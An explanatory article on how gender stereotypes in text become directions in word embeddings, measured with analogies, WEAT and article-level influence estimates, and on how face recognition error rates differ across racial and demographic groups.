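# Gender Bias in Word Embeddings and Racial Bias in Face Recognition: How Bias in Training Data Reaches Model Outputs

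## What the two technologies learn and what bias means in each

A word embedding is a list of numbers that represents a word, so that a computer can calculate with the word's meaning. A face recognition system makes a similar list from a photograph of a face and uses it to identify the person or to check whether two photographs show the same person. In both technologies, a program learns to produce these lists from a large collection of examples, using ordinary text for words and millions of labelled photographs for faces. Researchers have found that word embeddings pick up gender stereotypes from the text, and that many face recognition systems mistake one person for another more often in some racial groups than in others. Both faults are called bias, but they are different kinds of fault and need different measurements.

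### Words as vectors

In the 1950s, linguists such as Zellig Harris and J. R. Firth observed that words with similar meanings tend to occur near the same words. Jurafsky and Martin (2025), in the widely used textbook *Speech and Language Processing*, illustrate this with word counts from Wikipedia. Wikipedia is the corpus here, meaning the body of text that a language system learns from. Near the word *cherry*, the word *pie* occurs 442 times and *computer* twice. The same two counts are 5 and 1,670 for *digital*, and 5 and 3,325 for *information*. Each pair of counts is a vector, which one can draw as an arrow on a graph with *pie* on one axis and *computer* on the other. The arrow for *cherry* lies almost exactly along the *pie* axis, while those for *digital* and *information* lie almost exactly along the *computer* axis.

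The arrow for *information* is twice as long as the one for *digital*, but frequent words have long arrows whatever they mean. For this reason the usual measure of likeness, cosine similarity, ignores length and compares only direction:

cos(a, b) = (a₁b₁ + a₂b₂ + …) / (length of a × length of b)

The cosine is 1 when two vectors point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they point in opposite directions. In the example, it is almost exactly 1 for *digital* and *information* and 0.006 for *cherry* and *information*. Jurafsky and Martin add a third count, for the nearby word *data*, and get 0.996 and 0.018.

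A vector with one count for every word in the vocabulary would hold tens of thousands of numbers, nearly all of them zero. Practical embeddings are much shorter, with between 50 and 1,000 numbers. Word2vec, a software package from 2013, makes them by first giving every word a random vector. It then moves through the corpus and pairs each word with a true neighbour and with a few words picked at random. It estimates the probability that each partner is a true neighbour as 1/(1 + e^(−c·w)), where c·w is the numerator of the cosine formula for the two words' vectors. After each estimate, the program shifts the vectors slightly so that true neighbours score higher and random words lower. For example, the vector for *apricot* moves towards the vector for *jam* and away from the vector for *aardvark*. The text itself supplies the right answers, so nobody has to label anything, and any regularities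 in the text can end up in the vectors. The individual numbers have no clear interpretation, so nobody can look up the one that stands for gender.

Word2vec produces static embeddings, so *mouse* has the same vector whether the sentence is about a rodent or a computer. Later systems such as BERT, a language model from Google, produce contextual embeddings, in which the vector for *mouse* changes with the sentence. Embeddings remain a basic component of large language models, and the August 2026 edition of the textbook, Jurafsky and Martin (2026), still has a separate chapter on them.

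### Faces as vectors

A face recognition network also begins with arbitrary numbers, and training improves them by comparing photographs. The Federation of American Scientists' 2026 policy report *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes* describes the simplest form of this training. Developers show the network two photographs. If both show the same person, the training program adjusts the network's internal settings, typically tens of millions of numbers, to make the two resulting vectors more alike. If they show different people, it adjusts the settings to make the vectors less alike. Developers usually gather the photographs from the internet, and each one needs a label identifying the person. One well-known collection, MS-Celeb-1M, holds ten million pictures of about 100,000 public figures.

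*Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 3* (Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka, 2019), a study by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), describes the finished network as a generic extractor of identity information, which works on faces that were never in the training set. The network contains no list of people. To compare two pictures, one component finds the face in each picture, the network converts each face into a vector, and a comparison step gives the two vectors a similarity score. The system reports a match if the score reaches a preset threshold.

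The workplace surveillance system in *A Multi-Task Deep Learning Framework for Real-Time Intelligent Video Surveillance* (2026) uses typical current values. It converts each face into a vector of 512 numbers and accepts someone as a known employee only if the cosine similarity to a stored vector exceeds 0.4 and the distance between the two vectors is below 1.0. Distance and cosine express the same comparison. *FaceNet* (2015), an influential early system of this kind, used squared distance, which equals 2 − 2 × cosine for vectors of length one. A distance of 1.0 therefore corresponds to a cosine of 0.5, so the surveillance system's distance rule is stricter than its cosine rule. Scores from different vendors have no common scale, and a "confidence" of 80% need not mean that 80% of such matches are correct.

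### Gender classification, verification and identification

Three tasks that start from a photograph of a face are often called face recognition. Gender classification predicts whether a single photograph shows a man or a woman. Its categories are fixed in advance, and it does not identify the person. The surveillance system above also classifies gender, using a separate component that predicts age and gender.

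Verification, or one-to-one matching, compares two photographs and decides whether they show the same person, as when a phone unlocks or a border gate checks a traveller against a passport. Identification, or one-to-many matching, searches a reference database for the person in a probe image. In the basic version that *A Survey of Face Recognition* (2022) describes, the system scores the probe against every stored identity and returns the one with the highest score if that score exceeds a threshold. Otherwise it returns "not recognized". Investigators often switch the threshold off and have the software list, say, the 50 most similar faces for someone to look through. Such a search always produces candidates, even when the person in the probe image is not in the database.

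*Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018) tested three commercial gender classification products, but news coverage widely treated the results as evidence about face recognition. Grother and colleagues object that the study did not evaluate recognition. They still regard it as a fair warning that a person's demographic group can strongly affect software that processes faces.

### Error rates and the threshold

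Suppose a laboratory tests a system on 100,000 pairs of photographs of different people and 10,000 pairs of the same person. The laboratory then runs 2,000 searches of a reference database of 1,000 people, half for people who are in the database and half for people who are not. The counts below are invented.

| Rate | What it counts | Threshold 0.4 | Threshold 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| False match rate (FMR) | Different-person pairs wrongly accepted, of 100,000 | 100 (0.1%) | 10 (0.01%) |
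| False non-match rate (FNMR) | Same-person pairs wrongly rejected, of 10,000 | 50 (0.5%) | 200 (2%) |
| False positive identification rate (FPIR) | Searches for absent people that still return someone, of 1,000 | 632 (63.2%) | 95 (9.5%) |
| True positive identification rate (TPIR) | Searches for people in the database that return the right person, of 1,000 | 995 (99.5%) | 980 (98%) |

Raising the threshold from 0.4 to 0.5 cuts false matches to a tenth and quadruples missed matches. No threshold can eliminate both errors as long as the network gives some pairs of strangers higher similarity scores than some pairs of photographs of the same person.

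False matches are much more likely in identification than in verification because each identification search involves 1,000 comparisons. If each comparison has a 0.1% chance of a false match, the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 63%. Larger databases raise this chance further, although the calculation doesn't apply to some search algorithms, which do more than repeat independent comparisons.

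Real systems run at false match rates far lower than 0.1%. In *FRTE Demographics*, a running table of test results last updated in March 2025, NIST sets each algorithm's threshold to give three false matches per 100,000 comparisons overall. *Position* (2026), a paper on age estimation software, cites an official ceiling of 0.01% and reports that the best recognition systems miss fewer than 1% of true matches at that rate. Rates this small are hard to measure. Labeled Faces in the Wild, a popular test collection, has only 3,000 different-person pairs, so a system at the 0.01% ceiling would produce fewer than one false match on average, and the paper had to report its main results at a 1% false match rate.

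The measured error rate also depends on which people are compared. A random pairing often puts an old man with a young woman, who are easy to tell apart, and Grother and colleagues found that random pairing understates the errors to expect in practice. NIST's table therefore compares people of the same sex, age group and region of birth.

A demographic differential is a difference in any of these rates between groups defined by race, sex or age. Nearly all systems apply one threshold to everybody, so a fair comparison also uses one threshold and reports both false matches and missed matches for each group. Many academic studies have instead set a separate threshold for each group to equalise false match rates, then compared missed matches. Grother and colleagues criticise this practice because it hides any difference in false matches, where they found the larger gaps.

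Who an error harms depends on how the system is used. At a phone's lock screen, a false non-match makes the owner try again, while a false match lets a stranger in. In a police search, a false match can put an innocent person under suspicion. In a check for visa fraud, a higher rate of false non-matches helps the applicant who is cheating.

### Two meanings of bias

In face recognition, bias usually means unequal error rates. The Federation of American Scientists defines a system as biased against a group if it makes more errors on that group than on the general population. This definition works because two photographs either show the same person or do not, so a tester with good identity records can check each decision. Records do contain mistakes, such as a visa photograph filed under the wrong name, but each comparison still has a correct answer.

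In a word embedding, bias means a stereotyped association in the vectors, such as *nurse* lying closer to *she* than to *he* along the gender direction, the line along which such pairs differ. There is no single standard for what the vectors should be. One standard would place *nurse* equally close to both pronouns. Another would match the vectors to the actual share of women among nurses. A third would require only that the vectors reflect the corpus faithfully, so a stereotyped vector learned from stereotyped text would not be an error. The right standard depends on how the embedding is used. Jurafsky and Martin describe research that uses embeddings of old texts to trace past stereotypes, for which an embedding without those stereotypes would be useless. They also warn that a search for job candidates built on embeddings could rank documents lower if they contain women's names.

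*Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?* (2016), an early and much-cited paper on gender bias in word embeddings, had no set of correct answers to measure bias against, so it assumed that some words, such as *flight attendant* and *shoes*, are gender-neutral by definition. Its survey still asked people to rate stereotypes rather than bias, on the grounds that gender associations vary by culture and person.

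Gender classification falls between the two cases. A tester can check the output against a label, but the label is a judgement. Buolamwini and Gebru assigned the labels in their study based on names, titles such as Mr or Ms, and appearance. They found no documentation of whether the products were meant to detect gender identity or biological sex.

Each pair of photographs has a correct answer, but that does not settle how much inequality in error rates is acceptable. If errors fall from 2% to 1% for men and from 4% to 2% for women, the gap halves but the ratio stays at two to one. The Federation of American Scientists considers the gap more important in actual use, but warns that a high ratio in easy tests may predict a large gap in hard conditions. Grother and colleagues reported that, as of 2019, nobody had formally specified a tolerable difference for any biometric application.

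### Race, ethnicity, country of birth and skin tone

Comparing error rates by race requires dividing people into groups, and researchers do this in different ways. *FairFace* (2019), a collection of face photographs, distinguishes race, based on physical traits, from ethnicity, based on shared culture. An Asian immigrant in Latin America, for example, can be ethnically Latino. But FairFace's annotators sorted faces by appearance into seven races, including Latino, so the dataset does not fully maintain the distinction.

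Datasets can apply the same racial labels differently. In *One Label, One Billion Faces*, Khan and Fu (2021) trained a classifier on each of four datasets that use the categories Black, White, East Asian and South Asian, then had the classifiers label the same faces. The classifiers agreed strongly on some people and disagreed on others, and Khan and Fu concluded that each dataset encodes its own substantially distinct racial system. People from northeast India, for example, are South Asian by geography but may look East Asian to an annotator.

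Buolamwini and Gebru classified faces by skin type rather than race because racial categories change between countries and over time, and people who identify as Black in the United States have a wide range of skin tones. Skin tone also matters in photography, since default camera settings favour lighter skin. They used the Fitzpatrick scale, a six-type scale from dermatology, but acknowledged that it is skewed towards lighter skin. *AI-Face* (2024), a more recent dataset, instead uses the Monk scale, which was designed for computer vision. *FairFace* rejects skin colour as a measure because lighting alters it, it varies greatly within racial groups, and it is only one of the many dimensions of race.

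NIST's choice depended more on the available records. Its police photographs came with race labels, but its visa, immigration and border photographs came only with country of birth. Grother and colleagues used country of birth as a stand-in for race and included only 24 countries with relatively little long-distance immigration. They did not try to estimate skin tone, partly because the software for doing so might also be less accurate for some demographic groups. A result for people born in West Africa therefore does not necessarily apply to Black Americans or to everyone with dark skin.

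### From the world to the use of the output

Bias can enter, grow or shrink at five stages. It may start in the world, in who works as a nurse or whom the police arrest and photograph. The data then sample that world unevenly. Labeled Faces in the Wild, for example, drew on people in Yahoo news stories, and 77.5% of its images show men. Training turns the data into vectors, and a program uses the vectors to make a prediction, such as a match or a ranking of job applicants. Finally, someone acts on the prediction, perhaps by hiring an applicant or questioning a suspect.

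A fault at one stage can cause an error much later that looks like a different problem. Grother and colleagues give the example of a camera with too narrow a field of view, which cuts off the top of a tall person's head. The system might then reject that person at almost any later step, and its owner would have to trace the failure back to the lens.

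## How gender stereotypes in text become directions in word vectors

Skip-gram with negative sampling, the version of word2vec described above, raises the scores of true neighbours and lowers those of random words. Levy and Goldberg's *Neural Word Embedding as Implicit Matrix Factorization* (2014) showed that these two effects balance at a point that depends on pointwise mutual information, a measure of association that language researchers already used. With this result, we can trace an uneven pattern of pronouns from the corpus into the vectors.

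### From neighbour counts to vectors

Pointwise mutual information (PMI) compares how often two words occur together with how often they would do so by chance:

PMI(w, c) = ln [ P(w, c) / (P(w) × P(c)) ]

P(w, c) is the share of all word-and-neighbour pairs in the corpus that consist of the word w and the neighbour c. P(w) is the share of pairs that contain w, and P(c) is the share that contain c. PMI is 0 if the two words occur together exactly as often as expected by chance, positive if more often and negative if less often.

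Suppose an invented corpus has 1 billion pairs of a word and a neighbour. The neighbour is *she* in 1 million pairs and *he* in 2 million, and the word is *nurse* in 10,000. By chance, *nurse* would appear near *she* 10 times and near *he* 20 times, but the actual counts are 400 and 100. The PMI of *nurse* is ln(400/10) = ln 40, or about 3.7, with *she* and ln(100/20) = ln 5, or about 1.6, with *he*. The difference is ln 8, or about 2.1. The raw counts differ by a factor of only four, but PMI adjusts for *he* being twice as common as *she* in this corpus, which doubles the factor to eight.

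For every true neighbour, word2vec also draws k random words, for instance five. Over the whole corpus, *nurse* and *she* come up 400 times as a true pair and about 10 × k times as a random one. The best estimate of the probability that the pair is genuine is thus 400/(400 + 10k). The program's own estimate, 1/(1 + e^(−c·w)), equals that fraction when c·w = ln(400/10k). Levy and Goldberg derived the general rule:

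c·w = PMI(w, c) − ln k

The term ln k is the same for both pronouns and drops out of the comparison. Training therefore pushes the vector for *nurse* towards a position where its product with the vector for *she* is 2.1 higher than its product with the vector for *he*. (In practice word2vec draws common words slightly less often than their frequency would suggest, which lowers the target in this example to about 1.9.)

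The rule holds exactly only if the vectors are long enough. Levy and Goldberg used English Wikipedia with a vocabulary of 189,533 words, so a full table of PMI values would have had about 36 billion cells. Two sets of 500-number vectors, one for words and one for neighbours, contain only about 190 million numbers. Training can therefore only approximate the table, and it fits frequent pairs more accurately. Their word2vec vectors missed the best possible value of the training objective by 6% to 39%, depending on the settings. Because the vectors compress the table, words with similar neighbours tend to get similar vectors even if they rarely appear together. Levy and Goldberg knew of no formal proof that this must happen.

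GloVe, the other widely used method, starts from the counts themselves. Pennington, Socher and Manning (2014), in *GloVe*, explained the idea with the words *ice* and *steam*. In their corpus of 6 billion words, *solid* was 8.9 times as likely to occur near *ice* as near *steam*, and *gas* was about 12 times as likely to occur near *steam*. *Water*, which is related to both, and *fashion*, which is related to neither, had ratios close to 1. The ratios pick out what distinguishes the two words, and the logarithm of a ratio is a difference, so they designed the vectors to satisfy

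(a − b) · c = ln [ P(c | a) / P(c | b) ]

where P(c | a) is the probability that a neighbour of a is the word c. With *she* and *he* as a and b, *nurse* makes up 400 of every million neighbours of *she* and 50 of every million neighbours of *he*. The ratio is 8, and the target is again 2.1. In GloVe, then, the difference between *she* and *he* is a meaningful direction by design. The equation treats a social convention about nurses exactly as it treats the solidity of ice. *Correspondence Analysis and PMI-Based Word Embeddings* (2024) accordingly describes both methods as related to the same PMI table.

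### The gender direction in Google News

In *Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?*, Tolga Bolukbasi and four colleagues examined word vectors that word2vec had learned from Google News articles. The full set has a vector of 300 numbers for each of 3 million words and phrases, from which they kept 26,377 common lower-case ones. They noted that one might have expected little gender bias, since professional journalists wrote much of the text.

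A single pair of words is an unreliable guide to gender because the words can have other meanings. *Man* can also mean humankind, or be an exclamation or a verb, and *grandfather*, unlike *grandmother*, can be a verb, as in grandfathering a regulation. Bolukbasi and colleagues therefore took ten pairs, including *she* and *he*, *daughter* and *son*, and *Mary* and *John*, and subtracted one word's vector from the other's in each pair. They then applied principal component analysis, a technique that finds the line along which a set of vectors varies most. One line accounted for most of the variation among the ten differences, far more than any line does for ten random vectors. They took this line as the gender direction.

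They also checked the individual pairs against human judgement. Crowd workers in the United States suggested words that are gendered by definition, such as *waitress*, and words that carry a stereotype, such as *sewing* or *football*. A simple rule, which called a word female if it lay closer to *she* than to *he*, agreed with the workers on 92% of the words gendered by definition and 89% of the stereotyped words. The rule works almost equally well for both kinds of word, which is a difficulty for the correction algorithm that the paper then proposes.

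The occupations at the female end of the line from *she* to *he* were *homemaker*, *nurse*, *receptionist*, *librarian* and *socialite*, and those at the male end were *maestro*, *skipper*, *protege*, *philosopher* and *captain*. Ten workers rated each occupation as stereotypically female, stereotypically male or neutral. The rank correlation between their ratings and the positions on the line was 0.51, where 1 would mean an identical order. The order of the occupations was much the same in GloVe vectors trained on web pages, with a rank correlation of 0.81, so the pattern is not limited to one newspaper collection or one algorithm.

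For most occupations, though, gender is a small part of the vector. Across 327 occupations, the average absolute cosine with the gender direction was 0.08. For two random directions in a 300-dimensional space, it would be about 0.05.

Gender can also affect the distance between two words that have no gender themselves. On the line between *softball* and *football*, both *pitcher* and *receptionist* were among the five occupations closest to *softball*. When Bolukbasi and colleagues removed the gender component from the vectors, *pitcher* lost practically none of its similarity to *softball*, as expected for a word about the sport. *Receptionist* lost 67%, which suggests that it was near *softball* mainly because both words lay towards the female end of the gender direction.

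### Analogies and the excluded answer

The best-known evidence comes from analogies. To complete "man is to king as woman is to …", the standard method calculates *king* − *man* + *woman* and finds the nearest word vector, which is *queen*. Replacing *king* with *computer programmer* gives *homemaker*, the example in the paper's title.

Choosing such questions by hand can lead researchers to search for embarrassing answers, so Bolukbasi and colleagues also wrote a generator that takes only *she* and *he* as input and finds the other two words. It scores each pair of words x and y by cos(*she* − *he*, x − y), which is high when x differs from y in the same way as *she* differs from *he*. Pairs more than a distance of 1 apart score zero, which keeps the two words related in meaning. Ten crowd workers then judged each of the top 150 pairs. For 72 pairs, such as *queen* and *king* or *convent*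 and *monastery*, at least five workers accepted the analogy as appropriate. For 29 pairs, including *nurse* and *surgeon*, *sewing* and *carpentry*, and *cupcakes* and *pizzas*, at least five considered it stereotyped. Those 29 pairs are 19% of a list that the generator had selected for its alignment with gender, so the figure does not apply to the embedding as a whole.

Nissim, van Noord and van der Goot (2019), in *Fair is Better than Sensational*, pointed out a flaw in how people had used the standard method. The usual software excludes the three input words from the possible answers, so when asked to complete "man is to doctor as woman is to …", it cannot return *doctor*, however close that vector is. When they lifted the exclusion, the answer was *doctor*. Likewise, "man is to computer programmer as woman is to …" returned *computer programmer*. The generator also cannot pair a word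 with itself, because the difference between *doctor* and itself, for example, is zero and has no direction to compare.

Lifting the exclusion does not show that the vectors are free of bias, however, because it also breaks valid analogies. "Man is to king as woman is to queen" becomes "man is to king as woman is to king". On a standard test of analogies with known answers, such as plurals and capital cities, accuracy fell from 74% to 21%. The difference between the vectors for *man* and *woman* is usually too small to move the result closer to another word than to the starting word, so the unrestricted method tends to return the starting word whether or not a gendered counterpart exists. The restricted method returns the next-nearest word, and treating that word as evidence of how the embedding represents women overstates the result.

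The generator's output also depends heavily on its settings. When Nissim and colleagues fixed *doctor* as one of the words, the original settings gave *midwife* as its female counterpart, while other distance limits and vocabulary sizes gave *nurse*, *doctors*, *gynecologist* or *woman*. Bolukbasi and colleagues had kept only words among the 50,000 most frequent, which narrowly excluded *gynecologist*, at number 51,839. Whether *gynecologist* is a stereotype is also debatable, since the word may be close to *woman* because of the patients. Similarly, the standard method returned *veterinarian* when *dog* replaced *woman*.

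Selective reporting adds to the problem. A 2019 paper on racial bias published the analogy "black is to criminal as caucasian is to police", but Nissim and colleagues established with its authors that the query had accidentally been run backwards and had found the opposite. A later version of the paper replaced its examples. One of the new answers ranked 7,172nd on average among the possible completions in the closest reproduction Nissim and colleagues could manage.

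The objection does not apply to the evidence on occupations, because measuring an occupation's position on the line from *she* to *he* involves no search for a missing word and excludes no answers. These positions also agree with human ratings and with results from a second embedding. Nissim and colleagues themselves maintain that embeddings contain human biases, but consider analogies a poor way to detect them. Later work has relied more on comparing distances between whole sets of words, as the Word Embedding Association Test (WEAT) does.

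### A century of American text

If stereotypes in vectors come from the corpus, vectors from different periods should differ as society changes. Garg, Schiebinger and colleagues (2018) tested this in *Word embeddings quantify 100 years of gender and ethnic stereotypes*. They used nine existing embeddings, one for each decade from the 1910s to the 1990s, trained on texts from Google Books and the Corpus of Historical American English. For each occupation, they calculated the difference between its average distance from words for women, such as *she* and *female*, and its average distance from words for men. They then compared this difference with the share of women in that occupation in the US census.

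They first compared the Google News vectors with employment figures for 2015. The share of women in an occupation accounted for 50% of the variation in gender association across occupations, and occupations with about equal numbers of women and men showed little association with either gender. In the historical embeddings, the relationship was weaker but present in every decade, and a given association score corresponded to roughly the same share of women throughout. From the 1950s to the 1990s, occupations as a group moved closer to words for women as more women entered them. But in each decade, even occupations with equal numbers of women and men lay closer to words for men.

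Employment therefore explains only part of the association. Garg and colleagues also compared the vectors with the stereotype ratings that Bolukbasi's crowd workers gave to occupations. Among occupations with both kinds of data, the ratings accounted for 66% of the variation in the Google News vectors, and the employment figures for 45%. When the vectors associated an occupation with women more strongly than its workforce would predict, the raters usually did too, with a correlation of 0.81. The vectors would not show this agreement if they reflected only who does which job.

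The adjectives most associated with women also changed, from words such as *charming*, *placid* and *delicate* in 1910 to words such as *maternal*, *caring* and *emotional* by 1990. The largest change between neighbouring decades came between the 1960s and the 1970s, at the height of the women's movement. Words for competence, such as *intelligent* and *logical*, slowly became more associated with women from 1960 onwards, at a rate that would have made them gender-neutral shortly after 2020. Words for physical appearance showed no significant change.

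Rankings of single words are less reliable than these group averages. *Hysterical* was among the five adjectives most associated with women in 1920 and outside the top 100 in 1990, yet in the Google News vectors it is more strongly associated with women than *emotional* is. Garg and colleagues also caution that printed text from 1910 may not reflect what most people thought at the time.

New embeddings can also be trained on old text. Carlson, Bauer and Manning (2025), in *A New Pair of GloVes*, released updated GloVe vectors because the 2014 ones lacked words such as *covid*. The new vocabulary also includes *nonbinary* and *girlboss*. They think static embeddings are still useful for interpretability research and for projects with little data or computing power. They trained one of their two sets on a 2024 copy of Wikipedia and an archive of news articles from 1994 to 2010. They included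 the archive twice to balance the growth of Wikipedia, and it makes up about 74% of that corpus.

### Online text compared with images and the census

In *Online images amplify gender bias*, Guilbeault, Delecourt and colleagues (2024) compared the gender associations of 3,495 social categories in text and in images. The categories included occupations and roles such as *neighbour*. For images, they collected the first 100 Google Images results for each category in August 2020 and had people label the gender of the faces. For text, they used the same Google News vectors as Bolukbasi. They measured each category's average distance from five female words and from five male words, took the difference, and scaled it so that the most female category scored −1 and the most male scored 1. An image score of −1 meant all the faces were female, and 1 meant all were male.

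The two measures agreed moderately across the 2,986 categories available in both, with a correlation of 0.5, but the associations in images were stronger. Text classed 56% of categories as more male than female, and images 62%. For 685 occupations with employment data, the average scores were as follows:

| Source | Average gender score (−1 female, 1 male) |
|---|---|
| Google News text | 0.00 |
| US employment data, 2019 | 0.08 |
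| Google Images | 0.15 |

On average, the news text linked occupations to men less than actual employment did. This is consistent with the stereotypes that Garg and colleagues found, because a strong link between *nurse* and women and a strong link between *carpenter* and men can average to zero. The zero point for text also depends on the most extreme categories, which set the scale, whereas zero for images means equal numbers of male and female faces. Guilbeault and colleagues report similar results with other scaling methods and with vectors they trained on online news from 2021 to 2023.

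They also ran an experiment in which 423 people searched Google and then rated which gender they associated with each occupation. Some searched for descriptions of the occupations in news text, some searched for images of them, and a control group searched for unrelated things such as apples. The image group gave more gendered ratings than the other two groups, by 0.06 on average on the scale from −1 to 1, while the text group did not differ from the control group. For the occupation of model, the average rating was −0.32 after text and −0.62 after images.

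Guilbeault and colleagues attribute part of the gap to the fact that text can leave out a person's gender, while a photograph generally cannot. For example, a sentence about a doctor giving a test need not mention the doctor's gender.

### What writers leave out

Writers tend to mention what is unusual and omit what they expect readers to assume. Because of this tendency, called reporting bias, frequencies in text do not match frequencies in the world. Bolukbasi and colleagues note that *male nurse* is several times as common as *female nurse*, while *female quarterback* is many times as common as *male quarterback*. Someone who counted these phrases would wrongly conclude that nurses are more often male than quarterbacks are.

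The Google News vectors nevertheless place *nurse* closer to *female* than to *male*. Bolukbasi and colleagues explain that a word's vector depends on all the words that appear near it. *Male* is only one of thousands of words that appear near *nurse*, and many of the others also appear near words for women. Phrases such as *male nurse* may still have some effect, however. Bolukbasi and colleagues speculate that they may be why the vector for *male* itself lies slightly towards the female end of the gender direction.

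Leaving gender out of text can also hide a stereotype. If journalists stopped mentioning the gender of the people they wrote about, the associations between gender and occupation in their text would weaken, even if the proportion of men and women in each occupation stayed the same. A fall in measured bias between two corpora could therefore come from a change in society, attitudes or editorial style.

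A pronoun near an occupation does not necessarily refer to the person who does the job. *Sexist textbooks*, an analysis of 1,255 schoolbooks from 34 countries, gives the example "he went to the doctor". A program that counts neighbouring words records a link between *he* and *doctor*, although the man in the sentence is the patient.

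## Measuring gender associations and tracing them to source texts

A single word's position on the gender direction can depend on incidental factors, such as the word having a second meaning or appearing rarely in the corpus. The Word Embedding Association Test (WEAT) reduces this problem by comparing sets of words. Caliskan, Bryson and Narayanan adapted it from a test that psychologists use on people and introduced it in 2017 in *Semantics derived automatically from language corpora contain human-like biases*.

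### From reaction times to cosines

The Implicit Association Test (IAT), from 1998, measures how quickly people sort words into categories. A participant might press one key for flowers and pleasant words and another for insects and unpleasant words, then repeat the task with the pairings swapped. People are usually much faster in the first round, and psychologists take this as a sign that they link flowers with pleasantness. They report the difference in speed as an effect size, which is the difference between the two average reaction times (on a logarithmic scale) divided by the standard deviation. By convention, 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. The original flower and insect test, with 32 participants, had an effect size of 1.35.

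WEAT uses cosine similarity in place of speed. It needs two sets of target words, X and Y, such as words for science and words for the arts, and two sets of attribute words, A and B, such as male and female terms. Each target word w first gets an association score:

s(w) = average cosine of w with the words in A − average cosine of w with the words in B

The test statistic compares the two target sets:

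S = sum of s(w) over X − sum of s(w) over Y

The effect size, d, puts the difference on a standard scale:

d = (average of s(w) over X − average of s(w) over Y) / standard deviation of s(w) over all target words

The cosines in this example are invented:

| Target word | Average cosine with male terms | Average cosine with female terms | s(w) |
|---|---|---|---|
| *physics* | 0.25 | 0.18 | 0.07 |
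| *chemistry* | 0.21 | 0.20 | 0.01 |
| *poetry* | 0.19 | 0.20 | −0.01 |
| *dance* | 0.15 | 0.22 | −0.07 |

The test statistic is (0.07 + 0.01) − (−0.01 − 0.07) = 0.16. The average score is 0.04 for the science words and −0.04 for the arts words, a difference of 0.08. The standard deviation of the four scores is √(0.01/4) = 0.05, so d is 0.08/0.05 = 1.6. The largest possible value of d is 2.

A permutation test then checks how often an arbitrary division of the same words produces such a result. There are six ways to split four words into a first pair and a second pair, and their test statistics are 0.16, 0.12, 0, 0, −0.12 and −0.16. The p-value is the share of divisions with a statistic greater than the observed one. Here that share is zero, but only because there are so few divisions. Counting the original division makes it one in six, which is weak evidence. Two sets of eight words allow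 12,870 divisions, which makes the test much more informative.

The effect size does not depend on the scale of the scores. If all four were ten times smaller, d would still be 1.6. A high d means the scores separate the two sets of target words cleanly, even if every association is weak.

### Results for web text

Caliskan and colleagues used ready-made GloVe vectors, which Pennington and colleagues had trained on 840 billion words of web text. They also took their word lists from earlier psychological studies, so they could not adjust the lists to get a stronger result. For example, the male names included *John* and *Paul*, the female names *Amy* and *Joan*, the career words *salary* and *office*, and the family words *home* and *wedding*. They then repeated the tests with the word2vec vectors for Google News. The effect sizes for gender were as follows:

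| Target words | Attribute words | People (IAT) | GloVe, web text | word2vec, Google News |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Male and female names | Career and family | 0.72 | 1.81 | 1.89 |
| Mathematics and arts | Male and female terms | 0.82 | 1.06 | 0.97 |
| Science and arts | Male and female terms | 1.47 | 1.24 | 1.24 |

All six results for the embeddings were statistically significant. Caliskan and colleagues found every association they looked for in the GloVe vectors, including harmless ones such as flowers with pleasantness. In the word2vec vectors, nine of ten tests succeeded, and the one that failed compared the pleasantness of young and old people's names. The researchers point out that this test had few names, which were fairly rare in the news corpus.

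The effect sizes of 1.81 for web text and 0.72 for people do not show that the text is more biased, because the standard deviation reflects variation among words in WEAT and variation in people's reaction times in the IAT. An embedding blends the writing of everyone in the corpus, so it cannot show how much individual writers differ. *Can We Derive Explicit and Implicit Bias from Corpus?* (2019) adds that WEAT measures a mixture of explicit and implicit bias, while the IAT is meant to measure implicit bias.

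Caliskan and colleagues also tested whether the scores match real employment figures. For 50 occupations, they calculated each word's association with female terms and divided it by the standard deviation of its cosines with all the gender terms. These scores had a correlation of 0.90 with the share of women in each occupation in 2015 US labour statistics. The share of women accounted for 81% of the variation, compared with the 50% that Garg and colleagues found in the Google News vectors. The choice of occupations may explain part of the gap. Caliskan and colleagues needed single-word names, so they shortened *chemical engineer* to *engineer* and dropped occupations that no single word could cover.

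For first names that both men and women use, such as *Kelly* and *Tracy*, the word embedding's gender score had a correlation of 0.84 with the share of women among people with each name in the 1990 census. This suggests that the score measures gender association, since the census records who has each name, but the score cannot separate such facts from stereotypes.

### Which articles produce the score

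If gender associations come from the corpus, it should be possible to find the documents responsible. One could measure an article's effect by deleting it, retraining the embedding and seeing how much the WEAT score changes. Repeating this for each of more than a million articles would take far too long, so Brunet, Alkalay-Houlihan and colleagues (2018), in *Understanding the Origins of Bias in Word Embeddings*, developed a way to estimate the change without retraining.

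Their method relies on the way GloVe fits its vectors to a table of neighbour counts. Deleting an article lowers some of the counts, and the old vectors no longer fit the table as well as they could. Brunet and colleagues kept the neighbours' vectors fixed, which allowed them to adjust each remaining word vector separately:

new vector ≈ old vector − (change in the slope of the error) / (curvature of the error)

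The slope shows which way to move the vector to reduce the error, and the curvature determines how far. Because a vector has many numbers, dividing the slope by the curvature requires a matrix calculation. A WEAT score depends only on the words in its four lists, so for each article the researchers needed to adjust only the vectors of the listed words it contained. They then recalculated d and took the change as the article's contribution.

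They applied this to 1.4 million *New York Times* articles from 1987 to 2007. The test compared science and arts words with male and female terms, and the initial effect size averaged 1.14. To check the estimates, they deleted sets of 100 to 10,000 articles and trained five new embeddings for each set. They didn't delete single articles because the cosines between a few words can differ considerably between training runs, which would hide the effect of one article. Across two corpora and two WEAT tests, the estimates accounted for at least 98.5% of the variation in the actual changes. The estimates were too small when the association reversed direction, but the ranking of the sets was still correct.

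Deleting 1,000 articles, or 0.07% of the corpus, reversed the science and arts score. When Brunet and colleagues deleted the 10,000 articles that contributed most to the association in GloVe, the effect size in word2vec, a different algorithm, also fell, from 1.35 to 0.11. Accuracy on a standard analogy test did not change noticeably. Deleting 10,000 random articles made no significant difference to the GloVe score.

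Most of the 50 most influential articles were obviously connected to the result. Those that strengthened the link between men and science included the obituary of an astronomer at the US Naval Observatory and a list of new members of the Academy of Sciences, almost all of them men. Articles that weakened it included "For Women in Astronomy, a Glass Ceiling in the Sky" and interviews with female doctors and scientists. Some influential articles contained none of the listed science or arts words, only synonyms together with gendered words, so a search for sentences that mention both *she* and *physics*, for example, would have missed them.

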